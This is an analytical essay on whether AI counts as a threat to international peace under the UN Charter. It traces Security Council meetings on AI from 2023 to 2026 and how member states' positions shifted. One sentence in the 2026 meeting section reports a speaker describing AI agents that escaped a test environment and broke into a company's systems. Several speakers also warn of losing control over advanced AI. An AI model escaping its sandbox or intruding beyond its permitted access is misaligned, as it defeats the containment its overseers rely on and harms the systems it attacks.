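# Is artificial intelligence a distinct threat to international peace and security?

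## What counts as a threat to international peace and security?

The member states of the United Nations (UN) have given its Security Council the main responsibility for keeping international peace. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Since July 2023 the Council has held several formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), but governments disagree about whether the subject belongs there. Some see AI as a distinct danger that could lead to war and mass harm across borders in ways of its own. Others argue that its dangers are those of any powerful technology, that nobody yet understands them well enough to treat them as a security matter, or that they belong in a body where all states have a seat.

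Much of this disagreement is over facts about AI, but some of it is over the meaning of "threat to the peace." The UN Charter uses this term, and once the Security Council determines that such a threat exists, it can impose sanctions or authorize military force.

A student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) defines AI as the ability of machines to acquire and apply knowledge and to behave intelligently. That definition is loose but usable. Today the term mostly means software that learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out tasks with little human direction. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without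 further human action. Its software may be quite simple and need not include a frontier model.

### The Council's powers under the Charter

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is the governing law. Under Article 24, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council's powers depend on how serious it judges a matter to be.

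Article 34 sets a low threshold. It allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether its continuance is likely to endanger peace. Any member state may bring such a matter to the Council's attention. If one government accused another of using an AI system to attack its hospitals' computers, the Council could investigate without first deciding that the attack threatened the peace, let alone that AI did. But Article 34 covers disputes and situations, and a technology in general is not obviously either.

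Article 39 sets the higher bar. It opens Chapter VII, the part of the Charter under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and requires the Council to determine whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. According to the UN's guide to Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the Council must make this determination before it can adopt enforcement measures.

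Once the Security Council has determined that a threat exists, it can choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, or diplomatic ties. According to the United Nations guide, the Council has used arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions against states, groups and individuals, and has also created two criminal tribunals and a compensation fund. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to force under Article 42. The UN has no army of its own because states never concluded the agreements that would have put troops at the Council's disposal. The Council therefore authorises a peacekeeping operation, a coalition of states or a regional organisation to act.

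Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. How a government supervises the AI companies on its own territory looks very much like a domestic matter. If the Council wanted to compel governments to supervise these companies in a certain way, finding a threat to the peace under Article 39 would be the obvious way around this restriction.

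The General Assembly also has a role in peace and security, because the Security Council's responsibility is "primary" rather than sole. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope. Under Article 11, it may consider the general principles of cooperation in peace and security, including disarmament, as well as particular questions that states bring to it. Each state has one vote, and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority and are not binding. The Assembly must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires action, and under Article 12 it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks it to.

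As worded, neither of these limits would stop the Assembly from working on AI merely because the Council had held a meeting about it, because a general discussion is not the handling of a dispute or situation. The Assembly's competence does not exclude the Council either. Article 26 gives the Council the task of drawing up plans to regulate armaments, a subject on which the Assembly may also make recommendations. Little in these articles requires AI to be kept in one body, so a government that wants this has to argue that its preferred body would do the work better.

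### Discussing, warning and finding

Discussing AI in the Council, calling it a risk to peace, and finding under Article 39 that it is a threat are three different acts, but they are easy to confuse. One government may resist a meeting on AI as if holding it amounted to such a finding, while another may later cite the same meeting as proof that the Council regards AI as a threat.

A discussion of this sort is a thematic debate, meaning a Council meeting on a general subject rather than a particular conflict, and it needs no finding of a threat. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), the United Kingdom, which held the rotating presidency that month, announced the first AI meeting as a briefing on the "opportunities and risks" of AI for international peace and security. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of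 international peace and security* (2023), lists the meeting under the very broad agenda item of the same name. Malta used the same item in April 2024 for a debate on young people and security in the Mediterranean, according to the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024), so AI's place under it is very little evidence that the Council considers AI a threat. In the 2023 record, the president invites the outside speakers, among them Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, "in accordance with rule 39". That is a rule of procedure about inviting people to address the Council and is unrelated to Article 39 of the Charter.

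A minister can call AI a risk to peace in a speech, and the Security Council as a whole can do so in a joint statement or the preamble of a resolution. Such language carries political weight, and later drafters may build on it, but it does not by itself oblige any state to do anything.

An Article 39 finding requires a Council decision, and Article 27 of the United Nations Charter sets the voting rules. Procedural decisions need nine votes out of fifteen. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which is the basis of the veto. The Council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, so only a vote against counts as a veto. The Council treats its agenda as a procedural matter, so a single permanent member cannot stop it from discussing AI if nine members want to, but can block any finding that AI, or some use of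 AI, threatens the peace. Vetoes are not rare. In April 2024 alone, they stopped two draft resolutions, according to the UN Security Council assessment for that month.

### What a meeting looks like, and what comes out of it

The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a compendium of working methods, describes the Council's meeting formats. In a briefing, invited speakers address the Council and its members may then respond. In a debate, states outside the Council may ask to take part if the matter directly concerns them or they have a special interest in it. In an open debate, any of them may ask. Briefings are by far the most common format. Of the 30 formal meetings in April 2024, 22 were briefings, two were open debates and one was a debate.

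AI has come up in more than one of these formats. The 2023 meeting was a briefing, while the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* announces a high-level session on AI at which member states at large could exchange views. The format matters to the complaint that the Council has too few members to handle the subject. Most of the UN's 193 members usually cannot speak at a briefing, but in an open debate they can put their position on the record, even though they still have no vote on any result.

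Council members can also meet informally, in what is called an Arria-formula meeting. *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2020), published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, traces the format to March 1992. A Croatian priest wanted to give Council members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador and president of the Council that month, could find no formal way to arrange it, so he invited his colleagues to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Members have continued the practice since. One or more of them convene a meeting on their own initiative, others may stay away, and there is usually no official record or outcome.

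Members often use Arria-formula meetings when they cannot agree on a formal session. They did so in February 2013 to discuss the security aspects of climate change, and again in March 2018, immediately after a formal briefing on human rights in Syria failed in a procedural vote. But Security Council Report notes that an Arria-formula meeting in December 2018 on people with disabilities in armed conflict was the first step towards a resolution the following June. The format alone is therefore weak evidence that a subject lacks support, although a subject that never gets beyond it probably lacks it.

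A resolution, which the Council adopts by vote, is the outcome with the most legal force. It can contain binding decisions or only encourage or request action, and its document number does not indicate which. A presidential statement is a text that the president delivers on behalf of the whole Council. It needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so an elected member can block it as effectively as a permanent one. In this respect it is harder to obtain than a resolution, though it has less legal force. Members often settle such texts through what the UN Security Council compendium calls a silence procedure, in which the drafters circulate a text with a deadline and it goes forward unless someone objects in time. Press statements go through a similar process and carry even less weight. A meeting may also produce nothing beyond the speeches.

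### Narrow and broad readings of "threat"

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The narrow reading is based on what the drafters had in mind in 1945, which, according to an opinion article in The National (2026), was the classic problem of one state attacking or threatening another. On this reading, AI could hardly come before the Security Council except as a weapon in a particular confrontation between states. The wording of Article 39 gives this reading some support, because it lists "threat to the peace" alongside "breach of the peace" and "act of aggression".

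In practice, the Council does not confine the term to war between states. It has treated civil wars as threats to the peace since the Congo crisis of the early 1960s. The United Nations guide also lists "potential or generic threats", which are not specific to one country: terrorist acts, the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and the illicit trade in small arms. A more defensible narrow reading would require a close tie to armed violence, whoever commits it. Each of the generic threats in the guide has that tie, but the Ebola outbreak of 2014, which the Council also called a threat, does not.

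Supporters of the broad reading can cite the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992). This joint statement came from the Council's first meeting at the level of heads of state and government, held on 31 January 1992, just after the end of the Cold War. It says that the absence of war between states does not by itself ensure peace, and it also counts "non-military sources of instability" as threats, in four fields: economic, social, humanitarian and ecological.

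In the sentence after that passage, the leaders left the solution of these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", rather than claiming the work for the Council. Without that sentence, the passage would cover almost anything. By contrast, while acknowledging the responsibilities of other UN organs, the leaders called the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security and committed themselves to preventing the spread of technology for researching or producing such weapons. The statement as a whole was not an Article 39 finding, since the leaders did not invoke Chapter VII or impose any measures.

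Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore cite the 1992 statement with some justification. Its four non-military fields do not include technology. A government that sees AI mainly as an economic and social upheaval could extend the list to include it, but would then have to accept that the Security Council may not be the appropriate body to act. The precedent for Council action is stronger if a government treats AI as a means of making or using weapons, though it has to show that AI is actually connected to them.

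### What the courts have said

Judges have rarely had to decide how far the Council's freedom extends. The leading case is the 1995 appeal decision in the prosecution of Duško Tadić before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The Council had created the tribunal in 1993 under Chapter VII. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to do so, and that the tribunal therefore had no jurisdiction over him.

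The Appeals Chamber rejected the argument. It held that the Council exercises "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, and it described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, which lends itself better to legal determination. But the judges insisted that, because a treaty created the Council, its findings must at least remain within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. They set no further limits. War had broken out in the former Yugoslavia long before the Council acted, and Tadić had by then stopped contesting the finding that there was a threat to the peace. The ICTY judges' comments on limits are therefore general remarks made in a case about an actual war, and they offer little direct guidance on a finding about a technology.

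Their reasoning on civil war may be more useful. They accepted that internal conflicts can be threats to the peace because the Council had repeatedly treated them as such and UN members generally had come to share that understanding. If shared practice widens the term, then states that put on record their view that AI does not belong in the Council make it harder to claim later that a common understanding exists.

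The chamber treated the measures listed in Article 41 as examples, so the Council may choose others as long as they do not involve armed force. It also refused to judge a measure's legality by whether it later succeeded. By the same reasoning, if the Council first found a threat to the peace, it could set up a body to inspect some dangerous use of AI, even though the Charter does not mention such a body.

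Courts would have little control over such a finding. The ICTY judges quoted a 1971 statement by the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, that it has no power of judicial review or appeal over the decisions of UN organs. They claimed only an incidental power to review whether their own tribunal had been created lawfully, and conceded that the wider the Council's discretion, the less there is to review. One judge thought even this was too much and said so in a separate opinion. A further caveat is that the tribunal was ruling on its own right to exist.

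In practice, governments decide what counts as a threat. The article in The National argues that the power to define a threat is inseparable from the interests of the five states that hold a veto. Those interests are unusually direct in the case of AI, because most of the companies that build frontier models are based in two of the five, the United States and China.

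## What has the Security Council said and done about AI?

The Security Council met formally on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, and its members met informally before and between these dates. Speakers have proposed many measures, from regular briefings to enforceable international norms, but there is no sign that the Council has adopted a resolution or presidential statement on AI itself. Several governments changed their positions. Within nine months, the United States went from wanting the Council to help enforce norms on AI to rejecting global governance of it. Russia came to describe an AI race as a possible danger to humanity's future, but did not accept that the Council should deal with it.

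### The meetings

China was the first to raise the subject. In 2021, while it held the presidency, it hosted an Arria-formula meeting on the impact of emerging technologies on international peace and security. Its ambassador later said this had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time. The United Kingdom called the meeting it convened on 18 July 2023 the Council's first-ever discussion of AI. The two claims are compatible if the British one covers only formal meetings, and the UN press release *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* calls the 2023 meeting the first formal one on the subject.

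James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, presided over a Security Council meeting in July 2023. He told members that they were there "because AI will affect the work of the Council", according to the official record (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He mentioned strategic stability, deterrence, responsibility for lethal decisions on the battlefield, disinformation, and efforts by states and other groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

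The first of the three briefers, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also said he would recommend a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a narrower request, asking governments to develop the ability to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws. No standards for such tests existed, he said, so companies knew more than the governments dealing with them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that the Council consider setting up an expert working group on AI for peace and security. No member took up this idea in its statement, and the Council adopted no text at the meeting.

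Switzerland organised an Arria-formula meeting in May 2024 on how AI could help peacekeeping operations. The United States convened the next formal meeting, a briefing on 19 December 2024, as one of the main events of its presidency. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, presided. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to grapple with AI. He wanted its members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms".

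Guterres, who briefed the Council again, was at least as worried as Blinken. He said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI, and he called for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council that there was no evidence that the AI systems of late 2024 posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected later systems to surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within a decade or two, and to remain under human control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was mainly concerned with access to the technology, and asked for more public investment and a multilateral AI research institute. The United States, which wanted the Council to act, had invited both experts.

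Greece, France and the Republic of Korea organised another Arria-formula meeting in April 2025. On 24 September that year, Korea convened an open debate, which President Lee Jae-myung chaired. According to the UN's web page for the debate, *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), members were to discuss how to gain the benefits of AI while limiting its risks, share their approaches to responsible use, including by armed forces, and consider what role the Council might play. The debate continued the next day, with speakers from states outside the Council, such as Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

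Guterres briefed for the third time, along with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio said that if past trends continue, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He named three risks: a concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. He also asked for research on technical ways for countries that distrust each other to verify that all sides are keeping to an agreement. Choi was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the leading models. She wanted smaller systems that need less data and computing power, so that researchers elsewhere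 could build them too.

This debate produced the most detailed proposals for the Council itself. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. Somalia wanted the Council to support regular monitoring of new AI threats and to champion guidelines for peacekeeping and security operations. Guyana suggested including AI in peacekeeping mandates and using it to detect sanctions breaches. It said some parties were already using AI to evade sanctions. Poland, which was not a Council member, went further, saying the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people.

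France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. In 2023, one co-founder of an AI company had briefed the Council. The Indian Express reported that the speakers this time included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Bengio also returned, now as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly had created.

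Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" and that no company or nation could manage it alone. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions. Both men run companies that build AI systems, so they know the technology well but also have a commercial stake in how governments regulate it. Delangue described a recent attack in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into his company's systems. His company had used a Chinese AI model in its defence because comparable American models came with more restrictions.

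Bengio's warning was stronger in 2026 than in 2025, when he had asked governments to plan for the loss of human control even if it was unlikely. He now told them that the dangers were "real and imminent". In the remarks that The Indian Express quotes, none of the four asked the Council for a specific measure.

The next occasion is an open debate on technology and conflict resolution, due on 24 November 2026 under Latvia's presidency.

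### What the Council has adopted

The Council text closest to the subject is a presidential statement from October 2024, when Switzerland held the presidency and organised a briefing on how the Council could better anticipate the effects of new technology. Two months later, according to the United Nations transcript, a Swiss state secretary said that the statement expressed the Council's determination to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect international peace and security. By this description, the statement concerns science in general and commits the Council to paying attention, but to nothing specific on AI. Russia objects to AI as a separate subject in the Council, but it could have blocked the statement and did not, so it must have accepted that scientific advances are a proper concern of the Council.

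Some older Council texts treat technology as a tool for UN missions. In 2023 Ecuador recalled that it had co-sponsored resolution 2518 of March 2020, which supports wider use of new technologies to keep peacekeepers informed about their surroundings. It said a presidential statement of May 2021 had repeated the point, and argued that these technologies should include AI. That reading is reasonable, but it treats AI as equipment for peacekeepers and leaves open whether AI is a danger to peace.

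The Council appears to have adopted nothing on AI itself, though the evidence for the later meetings is indirect. In September 2025 several of the fifteen members cited General Assembly resolutions on AI, but none cited one from the Council. Slovenia said it was willing to consider having the Council recognise that international law must guide decisions on AI, which suggests the Council had not yet taken even this modest step. No member in 2025 referred to a finding under Article 39 that AI, or some use of it, threatens the peace. The Indian Express reported speeches from the September 2026 meeting but no agreed text.

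The General Assembly has adopted much more on AI than the Council. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions by consensus, a United States proposal on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese proposal on helping countries build AI capacity. That December it adopted a third, on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had introduced. According to Korea, 165 states supported it. In August 2025 the Assembly created the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. These resolutions are agreed texts, though they are not binding.

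### How positions moved

An official record exists of what governments said in 2023, but the statements quoted here from December 2024 and September 2025 come from the UN's automatic transcripts, which are unofficial and contain mistakes. In the 2024 transcript, for example, the president gives the floor to Ghana, but the next speaker is plainly from Guyana.

The United Nations press release on the 2023 meeting can mislead readers about what was said. According to the press release, Mozambique noted "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk and therefore called for an agreement between governments. In the official record, Mozambique's deputy minister says that a treaty would be crucial if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. The press release also omits Brazil's warning that the Council should not overly "securitize" AI, which was one of the main objections raised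 that day.

The table below shows the positions of the five permanent members and three elected ones.

| State | Year | Does AI threaten peace? | Should the Council act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 | Misuse can intensify conflicts | Discuss when and how to act against misuse |
| United States | 2024 | "Tremendous threats" if misused | Yes, help set and eventually enforce norms |
| United States | 2025 | Improper use can erode deterrence | Rejects global governance by international bodies |
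| United States | 2026 | Promises to be careful with an "amazing" technology | Share best practices, no global regulation |
| Russia | 2023 | General link is "somewhat artificial" | No, leave it to specialised bodies |
| Russia | 2024 | Unequal access to technology is a threat | No, not as a separate subject |
| Russia | 2025 | An AI race could pose an existential risk | No, premature |
| China | 2023 | Yes, if terrorists or extremists misuse it | Study AI in conflicts |
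| China | 2024 | It could endanger peace and stability | UN as main channel, no specific Council role |
| China | 2025 | Military misuse may lead to disasters | Yes, its role is "indispensable" |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | It could disrupt strategic stability | Yes, address the risks to peace |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | It could escalate conflicts | Grasp risks and benefits, no specific measure |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | Risk of miscalculation and escalation | Build safeguards, no specific Council measure |
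| France | 2023 | It could change the nature of conflicts | Work through the UN, no specific Council role |
| France | 2024 | Misuse can amplify threats | Yes, improve how it considers AI |
| France | 2025 | It endangers peace operations through disinformation | Yes, within its mandate |
| Switzerland | 2023 | It may | Yes, monitor developments |
| Switzerland | 2024 | Profound implications for peace | Yes, anticipate and act preventively |
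| Malta | 2023 | It could, if badly managed | Yes, monitor and address threats early |
| Malta | 2024 | Military uses need regulation | No specific Council role |
| Brazil | 2023 | Premature to see it mainly as a security issue | Respond to incidents, leave long-term work to the Assembly |

The United States reversed its position between December 2024 and September 2025. In 2023 the US representative had said that the Council already had experience with technologies with both civilian and military uses, and he welcomed further discussion of when it should act against their misuse. Blinken's call for enforceable norms was a stronger version of the same policy. At the Korean debate, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Donald Trump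 had succeeded Joe Biden as president in between, which explains the change better than any new evidence about AI.

In the same speech, Kratsios said that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and have destabilising effects, although he dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. He took much the same position in September 2026, when he told the Council that it and similar bodies should share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States therefore still takes part in Council discussions of AI, but opposes using them to build global rules.

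Russia's position has changed, but the change is easy to overstate. In 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the Council was not an obvious place to discuss AI, and he opposed any supranational body to oversee it. In December 2024 Russia said that technological inequality was itself a threat to international peace and security, which already differed somewhat from treating the link between AI and international peace and security as artificial. By September 2025 Polyanskiy was warning that a race to outpace rivals in a poorly understood technology could, like the arms race, endanger humanity's future. TASS, the Russian state news agency, headlined its report *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*.

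Polyanskiy's warning was about a race in which nobody makes a matching effort on safety. In the same speech he said it was "at the very least premature" to move sensitive discussions of military AI to the Council, where he thought Western states had too many seats. He asked members not to mistake this for Russia's view of the UN as a whole, whose coordinating role on AI Russia supports. Russia's view of the Council had hardly changed in two years, although its account of the danger had changed a great deal.

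China has moved towards supporting a larger role for the Council. In 2023 it suggested that the Council study the use of AI in conflicts, and in 2024 it described the UN as the main channel for governing AI without giving the Council a particular task. In 2025 it said the Council had an indispensable role in AI governance and in managing "non-traditional security risks", and asked it to promote a joint response to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. But China also objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to technological barriers between countries, so it would probably resist any Council measure that limited its access to AI technology. In 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

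The United Kingdom has always wanted the Council to discuss AI, but has said little about what the Council should do. Its 2024 statement focused on opportunities and mentioned a paper it was writing for the UN on AI in peacekeeping. In 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke of the prospect of superintelligence and of unintended escalation, but the remedy he offered was resilience, and he cited Britain's AI Security Institute and an international scientific report as examples. France's position has changed more. It gave the Council no particular task in 2023, asked it in 2024 to improve how it considers AI, and said in 2025 that the Council had "a specific role to play" in preventing conflict, peacekeeping and peacebuilding, as long as this fitted with work elsewhere in the UN.

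Of the elected members, Switzerland and Malta argued most clearly for an active Council in 2023. Switzerland said that the Council was responsible for following AI and the threat it might pose, guided by the General Assembly's work on the legal framework. Malta wanted the Council to push for strong governance of AI. Switzerland repeated its argument in 2024, while Malta's statement that year was mostly about ethics and human oversight. Other elected members disagreed from the start. Brazil preferred the General Assembly for long-term work, and Ghana said that drawing up principles for AI should not be left to the Council alone.

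By September 2025, support among the elected members was broader. Seven of the ten (Greece, Guyana, Panama, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia) saw some active role for the Council. Together with China and France, they would make up the nine votes needed to place AI on the agenda. A resolution setting binding rules would be much harder to pass, because Russia opposes setting them in the Council, the United States opposes global rules on AI altogether, and either could veto it.

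## Is there a specific link between AI and war, or only a list of separate trends?

In July 2023 the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy accepted that AI could do harm but denied that anyone had shown how AI as such threatens peace. Diplomats call such a connection a "nexus". A clearer term is "specific link", meaning a path from AI to armed conflict, or to similarly serious harm across borders, that depends on features of AI itself. A generic technological risk, by contrast, comes with any powerful new tool and depends mainly on who uses it. Hardly anyone regards murder as a danger of telephones, for example, even though criminals have used them to plan murders.

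### Polyanskiy's argument

Two English versions of the speech exist. In the UN Security Council's official record, Polyanskiy finds no concrete arguments for "organic interconnections" between AI and peace and security, "at least not yet", and calls attempts to establish a generic connection "somewhat artificial". The Russian mission published its own English text, Polyanskiy's *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, in which the missing thing is a "natural nexus" and the attempts are "somewhat far-fetched". In either version, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

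1. The British concept note for the meeting gives no concrete argument for a natural connection between AI and international peace and security.
2. It only lists unrelated technological trends, which one could apply to any field.
3. Like any advanced technology, AI does good or harm depending on who controls it and for what purpose.
4. Therefore the supposed general connection between AI and threats to peace is artificial.

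He added that experts would need years to assess the risks and that specialised bodies were already discussing them. These claims about timing and venue could be true even if there is a specific link between AI and war.

The first two premises are easy to check because the note is only four pages long. In the mission's text, Polyanskiy claims that the note itself "says" there are no concrete arguments for a nexus. The *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023), which the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, submitted, contains no such statement. She wrote that widespread military adoption of AI "will change the nature of armed conflict". She also wrote that AI could worsen existing risks, such as those from cyber capabilities, and create novel ones as it converges with other new technologies.

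The Russian complaint is much fairer as a criticism of the note's reasoning. Woodward asserted that AI would change armed conflict but did not explain how, and she gave no example of a novel risk from convergence. She listed biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction without connecting them. She said the danger to humanity as a whole came from more general AI technologies that did not yet exist. She developed the case of disinformation most fully, describing how realistic fakes could spread fear and division during a conflict. In support she cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their missions, but she did not say how much of that information involved AI.

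Even a neutral reader could take the British concept note as an argument about the people who use AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the meeting, summarised the risk as misuse by states and other groups, and predicted that members would disagree over whether the Council was the right forum. But a concept note only has to start a discussion, so its thin reasoning is better evidence of how the British drafted it than of whether AI is a distinct threat.

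The argument must therefore depend mostly on the premise about users, which other governments at the meeting shared. China called AI a "double-edged sword" whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it, and Ecuador called it a tool like any other technology. But neither drew Polyanskiy's conclusion. China still saw misuse by terrorists or extremists as a threat to peace, and Ecuador described the robotization of conflicts as a challenge that the Council could not neglect.

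They were right not to treat the premise as decisive. Plutonium also does good or harm depending on who holds it, yet in 1992 the leaders of the Council's member states called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace. Even when the danger depends on the user, it can be far greater with some tools than with others. The premise also assumes that a user always decides what the technology does, which is one of the points in dispute.

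Polyanskiy's own examples do not support his argument either. He accused American intelligence services of manipulating the algorithms of large technology companies, and Meta of permitting calls to kill Russians. Blaming the people behind the technology is consistent with his premise, but if the accusations were true, one state would be using AI against another, which is an ordinary complaint about international security.

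The word "generic" is the most defensible part of his claim, because someone can deny that AI in general threatens peace and still accept that some uses of it do.

### The chatbot's answer

Polyanskiy also told the Council that he had put the question to "the primary source", an AI chatbot. He read out its answer, which was that AI can pose certain threats to international peace and security but can also have a positive impact. The answer then listed three dangers: AI could help create powerful cyberweapons and automate attacks, it could control autonomous weapons, and it could spread disinformation that adds to social and political tensions. Polyanskiy concluded that AI agreed with Russia.

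On a plain reading, it did not. He had asked whether AI is a threat, and the answer was a qualified yes. For autonomous weapons, it included a mechanism that is closer to a specific link than anything in Woodward's note: such systems "could decide to use force without direct human involvement", with unpredictable consequences that could make armed conflicts worse.

On a more charitable reading, the chatbot's answer fits the narrow claim that no general connection exists, because the chatbot, like Woodward, listed separate uses without connecting them. But anyone who uses the answer to support that claim also has to accept the three particular dangers.

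None of this is evidence about AI and peace. A chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data, and a small change in the question can change the answer. Polyanskiy did not name the chatbot or give the exact wording of his question. In the official record he asked whether AI is a threat, but in the mission's text he asked whether it creates risks. He may have meant the exchange partly as a joke. Earlier that morning, Brazil's ambassador had opened his speech with a paragraph from ChatGPT and then admitted that it contained "conceptual imprecisions".

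### A technology like electricity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had made a better version of the Russian argument five years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than it resembles a weapon. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across the whole economy and that improves for decades. Unlike a missile, which exists to damage a target, AI has no single purpose. Horowitz pointed out that image recognition does much the same job when it tags holiday photographs as when it sorts drone footage for Project Maven, a US military programme. On this view, asking whether AI threatens peace makes as little sense as asking whether electricity does, and one has to ask about a particular use instead.

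Horowitz also argued that the effect of a technology on world politics depends more on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first wanted its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Machine guns favoured the attacker when only one side had them, but when both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

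These cases partly support Polyanskiy, because they show that inventions do not lead to war by any fixed path. But Horowitz did not conclude that AI has little to do with security. He expected the gap between strong and weak militaries to narrow if armed forces could easily adapt civilian AI. If military AI required its own research, the first countries to master it might pull further ahead. In a 2018 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he and his co-authors noted that past industrial revolutions had significantly changed the balance of power and international conflict. A technology can be like electricity and still matter a great deal to war. But such effects spread through whole economies and armies, so the Security Council may have no particular act or government to address.

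Brazil's ambassador said in 2023 that AI, unlike other innovations with implications for security, had developed mainly for civilian use, and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most. He was probably right about the effects, but civilian origins are a poor guide to military danger. Chlorine was an industrial chemical before armies used it as a weapon in 1915. Brazil also predicted "with certainty" that AI would have military applications.

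The comparison with electricity is also partly out of date, because Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which performs a single task, such as playing the board game Go. He set more general systems aside because experts disagreed about when they would arrive. A frontier model can now do many kinds of work, which makes AI look even more like a general-purpose technology. But electricity does not make decisions, so the comparison is weaker for AI agents, which can decide which steps to take.

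Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known recent version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, summarizes their argument in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). They expect AI to spread gradually and unevenly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because institutions change slowly, avoid risk, face regulation and have to pay to integrate new systems. Sullivan gives the example of health care, where mature AI tools exist but doctors hesitate to use them, partly because they may be liable for any harm.

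If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies have time to adapt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour building defences across society over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety.

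However, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, which they say has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" (quoted in Sullivan). A diplomat who cited the 2025 essay against Council action on AI weapons would therefore be applying it to a subject it excludes.

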